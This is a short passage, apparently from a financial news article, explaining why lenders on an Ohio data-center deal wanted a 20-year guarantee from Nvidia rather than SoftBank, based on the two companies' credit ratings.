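The credit ratings help explain why the landlord wanted a guarantee from Nvidia rather than SoftBank. S&P raised SoftBank's rating to BB+ in 2024, one step below investment grade, so a guarantee from SB Energy's parent would not have given the project an investment-grade backer. Moody's and S&P both rated Nvidia in their double-A ranges in 2025, well above the investment-grade threshold. Those ratings predate the Ohio deal, and the guarantees only begin in 2028. The lenders will then be relying on Nvidia to keep a strong rating for 20 years.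 Intel was the dominant chipmaker 20 years ago, so Nvidia's current position may not last that long.
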